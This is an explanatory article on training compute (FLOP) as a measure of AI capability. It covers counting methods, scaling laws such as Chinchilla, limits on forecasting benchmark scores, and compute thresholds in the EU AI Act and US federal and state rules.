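# Training compute as a measure of AI capability, and the search for a better one

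## What is training compute, and how is it counted?

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For several years researchers have used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability, and lawmakers have since done the same. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

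Training compute is an appealing measure for mostly practical reasons. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, that outsiders such as cloud providers can help verify it, and that it rises with cost, so rules based on it fall on the richest developers. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk. Better algorithms now get more out of each operation, and a growing share of models' usefulness comes from work done after the stage that the figure mostly measures. Researchers have proposed replacements, including a model's error in predicting text, indices that combine many tests, and the length of the tasks a model can finish, but none has won general agreement.

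FLOP measures the total work done, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip does it. NVIDIA's H100, which many developers have used for training, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. One H100 running continuously at its peak speed would take about 1,200 years to do the same work.

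### Where the operations go

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which in Llama 3 average about four characters of English. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report by Meta's Llama Team, defines post-training as any training outside pretraining. This includes fine-tuning on example answers and adjusting the model towards answers that people prefer. Inference is the use of the finished model, and its compute does not count as training compute.

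The share of training compute used after pretraining varies a good deal between models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put Llama 3.1 405B's fine-tuning at roughly 1% of its pretraining compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, they put post-training at about 20% of the total. The Llama figure is an educated guess based on batch sizes Meta published, and most developers publish even less.

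### Counting from the model

The usual estimate of training compute needs only two inputs:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass takes four more, two to carry the error signal to the previous layer and two to work out how the parameter should change. Erben and colleagues note that a frozen parameter, which the developer has chosen not to update, takes four operations instead of six, as one would expect if the chip doesn't calculate an update for it.

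Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 810 billion. A thousand-token answer would therefore take a little less than one second on a single H100 running at peak speed. The model would have to process about 47 trillion tokens in total, three times the number in its training text, before inference used as much compute as pretraining.

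The formula leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others in the same passage. Attention takes more compute per token as the passage gets longer, but the omission makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a set of instructions for timing the chips, includes a layer-by-layer count that is 9% above 6N at a passage length of 8,192 tokens. Erben and colleagues' detailed count for the whole run is 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6% above the simple estimate.

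It can matter a lot for small models, though. With 15 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3.1 8B. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 3.85 × 10²⁴ for the same model, five times as much. NVIDIA's layer-by-layer formula gives a result within a few percent of the larger figure if we assume that every training passage was 131,072 tokens long, the most the finished model accepts. Meta used passages of that length only in the last stages of pretraining, so the smaller figure is probably much closer to the truth.

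### Counting from the chips

The second method ignores the model's design and starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips really achieve. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The Llama Team reports 38–43% for the 405B model. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, which covers every size in the family, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for it, or about 78 days on 16,384 chips. Taking 40%:

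(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 16% above the 6ND figure. Downtime explains part of the gap. The Llama Team says that useful training took up a little over 90% of the elapsed time, and the rest was lost to hardware failures and restarts. Counting only 90% of the hours lowers the total to about 4.0 × 10²⁵. The hours may also include some post-training, since Meta gives them as the total for training the model.

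The two counts agree well, but they are not fully independent. Engineers calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model's design requires by the number the chips could have done in the same time, so Meta's 40% already depends on a count based on the model's design. Without Meta's figure, an outsider has to guess the utilisation, and the typical range of 30–50% gives between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B.

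For this reason Epoch AI prefers to count from the model where the details are public, according to *Estimation*, the methods page for its widely used public database of AI models. Erben and colleagues recommend the chip method to regulators, who can ask for the logs, because it works for any training technique and exposes less about a model's design. They compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

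Most leading developers now publish neither set of inputs. Epoch AI gives its estimates 90% confidence intervals, which range from a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for those it labels speculative, such as GPT-4. When even the hardware is unknown, it sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns that anyone studying whether compute predicts scores has to exclude those entries, because their compute figures were derived from scores in the first place.

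### Why two honest counts can differ

Number format is the simplest case. The H100's peak doubles to 1,979 trillion FLOP per second when the numbers are 8 bits long instead of 16. In NVIDIA's timings, 576 chips finished one training step of the 405B model in 17.5 seconds with 16-bit numbers and 11.0 seconds with 8-bit numbers, though the operation count was the same. Equal FLOP can therefore take quite different amounts of time and money, and using the wrong format's peak in a chip-based count makes the result wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues both count every operation as one, whatever its format. Erben and colleagues argue that at equal FLOP the format makes only a marginal difference to performance. For experimental models with 1-bit parameters, they suggest a coefficient of 0.16 instead of 6, but they derive it from energy use, so it measures electricity rather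 than operations.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so N should be the number of active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, putting the total into the formula overstates its compute tenfold. Using active parameters seems to be settled practice. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does so in its table of training compute, as do Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues.

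Whether to count recomputation is less settled. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. A developer short of memory can discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which turns 6ND into 8ND, a third more arithmetic for the same model. Meta trained on passages of 8,192 tokens without recomputation. The extra third belongs in the total if the goal is to count the operations the chips performed rather than those the model required.

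Discarded runs raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Developers train many experimental models before the one they release, and sometimes abandon a branch of the main run. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* excludes these runs by defining training compute as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. Erben and colleagues also exclude them, arguing that experiments advance the field in general and do not change the released model's parameters.

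Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers should count all the compute they use upstream of the final system. They object to earlier guidance that would omit recomputation and discarded branches. They worry that once a legal duty depends on the total, developers have an incentive to move work into whatever category the rules leave out.

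The example they press hardest is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can become capable with little training of its own. Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the compute for DeepSeek-R1, which served as one of its teachers. The figures in *Scaling with Collapse* for Google's Gemma 3 12B give an idea of the stakes:

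| What the count includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.34 × 10²⁴ |
| Plus running the teacher to produce training signals | 2.46 × 10²⁴ |
| Plus training the teacher | 5.80 × 10²⁴ |

The model is the same in every row, and the total more than quadruples.

Generating training data can take far more compute than the rest of training. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from games against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move by search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, some 540 times the 10¹¹ FLOP used to train on that move. They would count the search, because the games depended on the network's current state and would have been much less useful for training another network. They would exclude the compute used to make a reusable set of synthetic text, because another developer could just as well have bought the text. They concede, however, that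 the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities.

Casper and colleagues make two exceptions to their broad rule. Developers need not count the compute used to produce models and data that others openly released, and they may leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against the second exception because safety training often improves a model in other ways, and nobody can cleanly separate safety work from other work. Casper and colleagues accept this difficulty and would ask developers for a written justification that an auditor can check.

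Much of this dispute arises because people use the number for different purposes. A researcher who wants to predict a released model's ability has good reason to ignore failed experiments, because they add nothing to its parameters. A regulator has to consider how developers will respond once the definition is public, so the broad count looks safer, though it takes more work. The disagreements also differ greatly in size. Legal thresholds are set at powers of ten, so a 1.4-fold difference matters only for models near a threshold, whereas counting a teacher model's compute can put a developer well over one.

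### Loss and perplexity

Training compute measures what goes into a model. The most direct measure of what comes out of pretraining is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Researchers usually measure it on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the right ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8:

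Loss = (ln 2 + ln 8) / 2 = (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 ≈ 1.39

Perplexity = e^1.39 ≈ 4

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Because loss is averaged over tokens, both measures depend on how the developer splits text into tokens. In a sample of English, Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters and Llama 2's average 3.17, so the two models' losses per token are not directly comparable. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to replace compute with loss as the standard measure.

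### Capability, benchmark scores and risk

People arguing about compute often confuse capability, benchmark scores and risk. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program. A benchmark score comes from trying to measure capability with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Risk is the chance and severity of harm once people can use the model.

Benchmark scores can change for reasons that have little to do with capability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, the Llama Team's 8B model scored 69.4 when the prompt included five sample questions with answers, and 73.0 when it included no samples but asked for step-by-step reasoning. The team also tried ending the 8B model's pretraining with practice problems from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and its GSM8K score rose by 24%. Some of that gain may be real skill at arithmetic,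 but the score alone is not enough to tell how much. The gain for the 405B model was negligible. Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data for its released models.

Loss is less directly related to anything people care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls it meaningless in itself, because someone has to relate it to benchmarks and then show that the benchmarks match real-world ability, which is notoriously hard. The institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, still favours limits on FLOP because nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, and by then it may be too late.

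A model's risk also depends on more than its capability. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, an AI developer critical of compute rules, separates the objection that factors other than compute affect capability from the objection that factors other than capability affect risk. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, likewise distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. It gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen, a capability that may pose an unacceptable risk. It describes risk thresholds as the more direct basis for decisions, if risk can be estimated robustly. How much harm such a capability does depends partly on who can use the model and whether safeguards block the answer.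 Meta let people download Llama 3.1 405B and run it on their own machines, but the model's training compute would still have been 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if Meta had offered it only through a monitored service.

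## Why did training compute predict capability so well?

Researchers came to treat training compute as a proxy for capability because it predicts pretraining loss very well, though it predicts task scores much less closely. In comparisons of released models, part of the apparent effect of compute comes from things that grew alongside it, such as budgets and know-how.

### Compute becomes the natural axis

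Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, along with the network's shape, the length of the passages and the number of tokens between updates. Loss fell smoothly as they increased parameters, data or compute, so long as nothing else was holding the model back. When they spent the compute in the best way they could find, the relation was:

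L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is training compute. Under this law, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. Formulas that predict loss from model size, data or compute are called scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues found that these trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off at the upper end, though they noted that the curves must flatten eventually.

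The network's shape made surprisingly little difference. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" showed that, with the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent. I think this finding, though less famous than the power law, did as much to make compute the natural single axis for comparing models.

If design details hardly matter, developers choose only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and compute is roughly six times the product of the two. Each compute budget then has a best split between them, so the lowest loss a developer can reach depends only on compute.

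### Chinchilla corrects the balance

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they called for about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this approach with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion, and trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

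Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested how to split compute between parameters and training tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed compute at nine levels and varied the model's size. At each level, loss fell and then rose as size increased, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest saw too little text. The size with the lowest loss followed a regular trend as compute grew. This method and two others all indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each.

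Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and which developers usually lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) points to other causes. It reproduces the older law, then removes the differences one at a time and tracks the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Counting the last layer's operations, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, brings the exponent to 0.70. Correcting the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowers it to 0.60. Tuning the optimiser's settings lowers it to 0.52, close to the 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. The runs that gave 0.52 had no learning-rate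 decay, so the decay schedule was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. The result supported the law, but also showed that two models with equal training compute could differ by almost eight points on a standard exam.

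### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know for certain which word comes next. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third the penalty for finite training. The constants they published are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla:

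L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times the compute, split evenly, gives about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

More compute cannot bring the loss below 1.69. Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.25 above that, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining gap. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07, while the next lowers it by 0.05 and takes ten times as much compute.

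The formula also shows how much compute Gopher's poor balance wasted. It gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, which a model with Chinchilla's proportions could reach with about a quarter of the compute.

The constants are less certain than their wide use suggests. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of the points in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β too coarsely in print, and their fitting program had stopped too early, as they later confirmed. Their error margins were a sign of a problem, because margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs and they had probably done fewer than 500.

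| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, published constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |

By the last row the two fits differ by about 0.07, as much as the gain from the first tenfold increase. The fitting method still matters, too. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits 217 of the smaller runs and gets a floor of 1.91 or 1.89, depending on whether the fit minimises errors in the loss or in its logarithm. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap between the small runs and the large one widens. Forecasts of loss far beyond the fitted range should therefore have wider error bars than they usually do, although none of this casts doubt on the smoothness of the curve.

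### Sudden abilities

Loss is an average over billions of tokens, but people want to know whether a model can do a particular job. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. It called them emergent and argued that nobody could predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

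Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps were a "mirage" created by the choice of score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. As p rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers jumps from 0.6% to 11% to 60%.

The choice of scoring method explains some jumps in ability but probably not all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that, at a given difficulty, a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, however its answers are scored. The task is artificial, so the result shows that real jumps are possible but not how common they are. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. In some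 cases, models that differ only in their random starting values split into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

A jump that comes from how a test is scored can still matter for forecasting. A program with one wrong line may not run, so an all-or-nothing score is often the one users care about.

Researchers have made some progress in predicting sudden jumps in capability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tunes small models on a task to predict when larger models, trained with up to four times as much compute, will learn to do it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which models reach 80% accuracy on a set of simple tasks. The order was similar even across model families from different developers, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 between Amber and the OLMo-2 models. The order in which models gain abilities may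 therefore be easier to predict than when they will gain them.

### Why task scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice tests are useful for studying why benchmark scores are hard to predict from training compute, because researchers can trace every step from a model's probabilities to its score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced these steps for five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed training compute across the models in a family.

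ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions. For about 90% of them, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer, out of everything in its vocabulary, had a correlation with compute above 0.75. The share fell to about 40% when the measure compared the right answer's probability only with those of the other listed choices. It fell further when the measure recorded only whether the right choice had the highest probability.

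Forecasting a model's accuracy requires forecasting the probabilities it gives to wrong answers as well as to the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, and that of a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the right answer has improved, but its accuracy on that question has fallen from one to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, a continuous measure that gives partial credit for probability, but it did not restore the lost correlation with compute, so smoother scoring is evidently not enough on its own.

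*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed loss in a smooth, predictable way on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance was noisy, rose abruptly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale or showed no trend. Small changes in method could alter the pattern. Commonsense QA, a test of everyday reasoning, gave a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, which offered fewer answer choices. Some of the irregularity may therefore be avoidable. Averaging over many tasks also reduces it, which is one reason researchers have since built benchmark indices.

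### Forecasting scores anyway

Forecasts work best when one team keeps its training recipe fixed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, using runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. On runs up to 6.7 times larger, the average error was below three percentage points. But the fit leaves out runs that scored within five points of chance, so it is little help in predicting when an ability first appears.

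*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses compute to predict a model's loss on the correct answers for each of 17 tasks, then uses that loss to predict accuracy. For a run of 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP not used in the fitting, it predicted an overall score of 0.384, and the measured score was 0.387. These are impressive results, but at a small scale. Even the largest run in the two studies used less than a hundredth of the compute at which the AI Act's presumption applies.

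Comparing models from different developers is harder. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of predicting scores on six benchmarks, using 38 models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict scores in the next. To allow for models like Gopher, whose size and training data were out of balance, they replaced each model's pretraining compute with the smallest amount that could reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula.

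Some of their methods went straight from compute or release date to the benchmark score. Others went through an intermediate measure of general ability. One of these was Elo, a rating that comes from people choosing between two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the single factor that accounts for most of the variation across a set of benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the leading models of each period, on a scale where a perfect score is 1:

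| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step routes, though there were few leading models to test on, so the exact ranking is noisy. When Pimpale and colleagues used each measure directly to predict the scores of all the models, rather than just the leaders, compute did better, with an error of 0.102 against 0.146 for date. Date seems to work well at the frontier because it reflects better methods as well as larger budgets.

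They then forecast the scores of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They used release date as the input because most leading developers no longer disclosed training compute. They predicted that in January 2026 agents would fix 54% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with simple agent software, and 87% with the best available. The two forecasts differ so much because the software around a model strongly affects its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs with their simple set-up and 62% with the best public one, although its training compute was the same both times.

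In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score developers can reach by post-training a model with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones, mostly of models that anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models at a given level of compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated ceiling was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

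To see whether the ceilings last, they fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception. Over the period they studied, the estimated ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Pretraining compute thus seems to limit knowledge more firmly than it limits mathematical skill, where better training methods account for much of the improvement.

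Zhang and colleagues also found that raw pretrained models with more compute often scored lower than models with less, whereas the ceiling after post-training rose steadily with compute. Compute is better at predicting what developers can get out of a model than what a particular model will score. Even for the ceiling, taking compute into account improved predictions moderately. A flat line that ignored compute had an average calibration error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

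### How much of the credit belongs to compute?

In their experiments, Kaplan and Hoffmann and their colleagues varied model size and the amount of data and held most other things constant, so the fall in loss was an effect of scale. Comparisons of released models don't hold those other things constant. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows about tenfold in two and a half years. In that time developers also improve their methods, clean their data and gain experience. In a simple plot of scores against compute, all of the resulting gains appear to come from compute.

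Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these influences in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's MMLU-Pro score by its training compute, release period and developer, and attributed whatever remained to the individual model. With period and developer held constant, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to 69% correct.

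Training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and about 47% was specific to the individual model. Among models from the same developer and period, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th. Compute also had a weaker effect among the major developers' larger models, where a tenfold increase had an effect of 0.47, enough to raise a score from 50% to 61%. Errors in the compute figures could explain some of that weakness, because many of the figures for large proprietary models are estimates by outsiders.

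For the best models, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to scale. This result rests partly on an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which looks too high because 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would need more than three years to do that much work. The broad conclusion still seems to hold, though. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 the log-odds rose by 2.5. In their statistical model, compute contributes 2.9, partly offset by a penalty for GPT-4.5's poor efficiency. If the true compute were ten times lower, it would still contribute about 2.1. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates and again found that scale was the main driver at the frontier.

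Their method cannot fully separate the effect of compute from the effects of money and skill. It adjusts for lasting differences between developers, but a company may well give its largest run its best data and most experienced engineers. Any benefit from the better data and engineers would show up as an effect of compute.

Compute could still predict capability well because models differ in it so much. In the sample of 809 models, one at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, which is enough to outweigh most differences in efficiency. Those differences matter more among models with similar compute. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gap hardly matters in a comparison between a small research model and a leading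 commercial one, but it can easily put two equally capable models on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

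## How did training compute become a trigger in AI law?

Governments began writing training compute into their rules in late 2023. The European Union (EU) chose a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the United States chose 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that the largest model of that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's threshold therefore covered leading models that already existed, while the American one would cover only their successors.

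### Which rule uses which number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, was the first rule with a compute threshold. A company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the federal government about its training plans, report how it protected the model's weights (its parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

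The EU's figure is part of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

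The Biden administration used 10²⁶ again in January 2025, in an export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule restricted exports of the weights of "controlled models" above that threshold, to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, days before companies had to start complying.

By then, state legislators had taken up the idea. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, and it sets a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. It takes effect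 on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

### What counts towards the total

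Executive Order 14110 did not specify which stages of training counted. The most detailed legal answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on these guidelines, though they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The guidelines first use compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The test is whether the model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10²³ because it is typical of models with about a billion parameters, the size that the Act's recitals associate with general ability. The test is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

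For the 10²³ test, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10²⁵ test they have to count more broadly, including as a general rule all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples on both sides:

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Yes |
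| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Experiments that help only through lessons for the staff | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
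| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked the best 10 without generating the others. This rule is stricter than the advice of Erben and colleagues, who would have left out reusable synthetic text. The Commission agrees with them on experiments and recomputation, where it rejects the broad count that Casper and colleagues wanted.

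Distillation is the exclusion most likely to matter. For Gemma 3 12B, the Commission's rules probably count the compute for running the teacher model but not for training it, so the count comes to less than half of the full total. A company could therefore train a very large teacher, keep it in-house and sell a capable student model that stays below the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute.

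Providers can estimate training compute from the model or from the chips used to train it, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A company could report 9.0 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true total was as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. The margin exists partly because providers must make their first estimate before the main pretraining run starts. They have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that the model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission also treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's life, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through further training, even after release.

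California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU also counts post-training. But SB 53 has no rules on synthetic data, teacher models or recomputation, and it sets no margin of error, so two developers with identical models could interpret it differently and reach different totals.

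### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the cutoff would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

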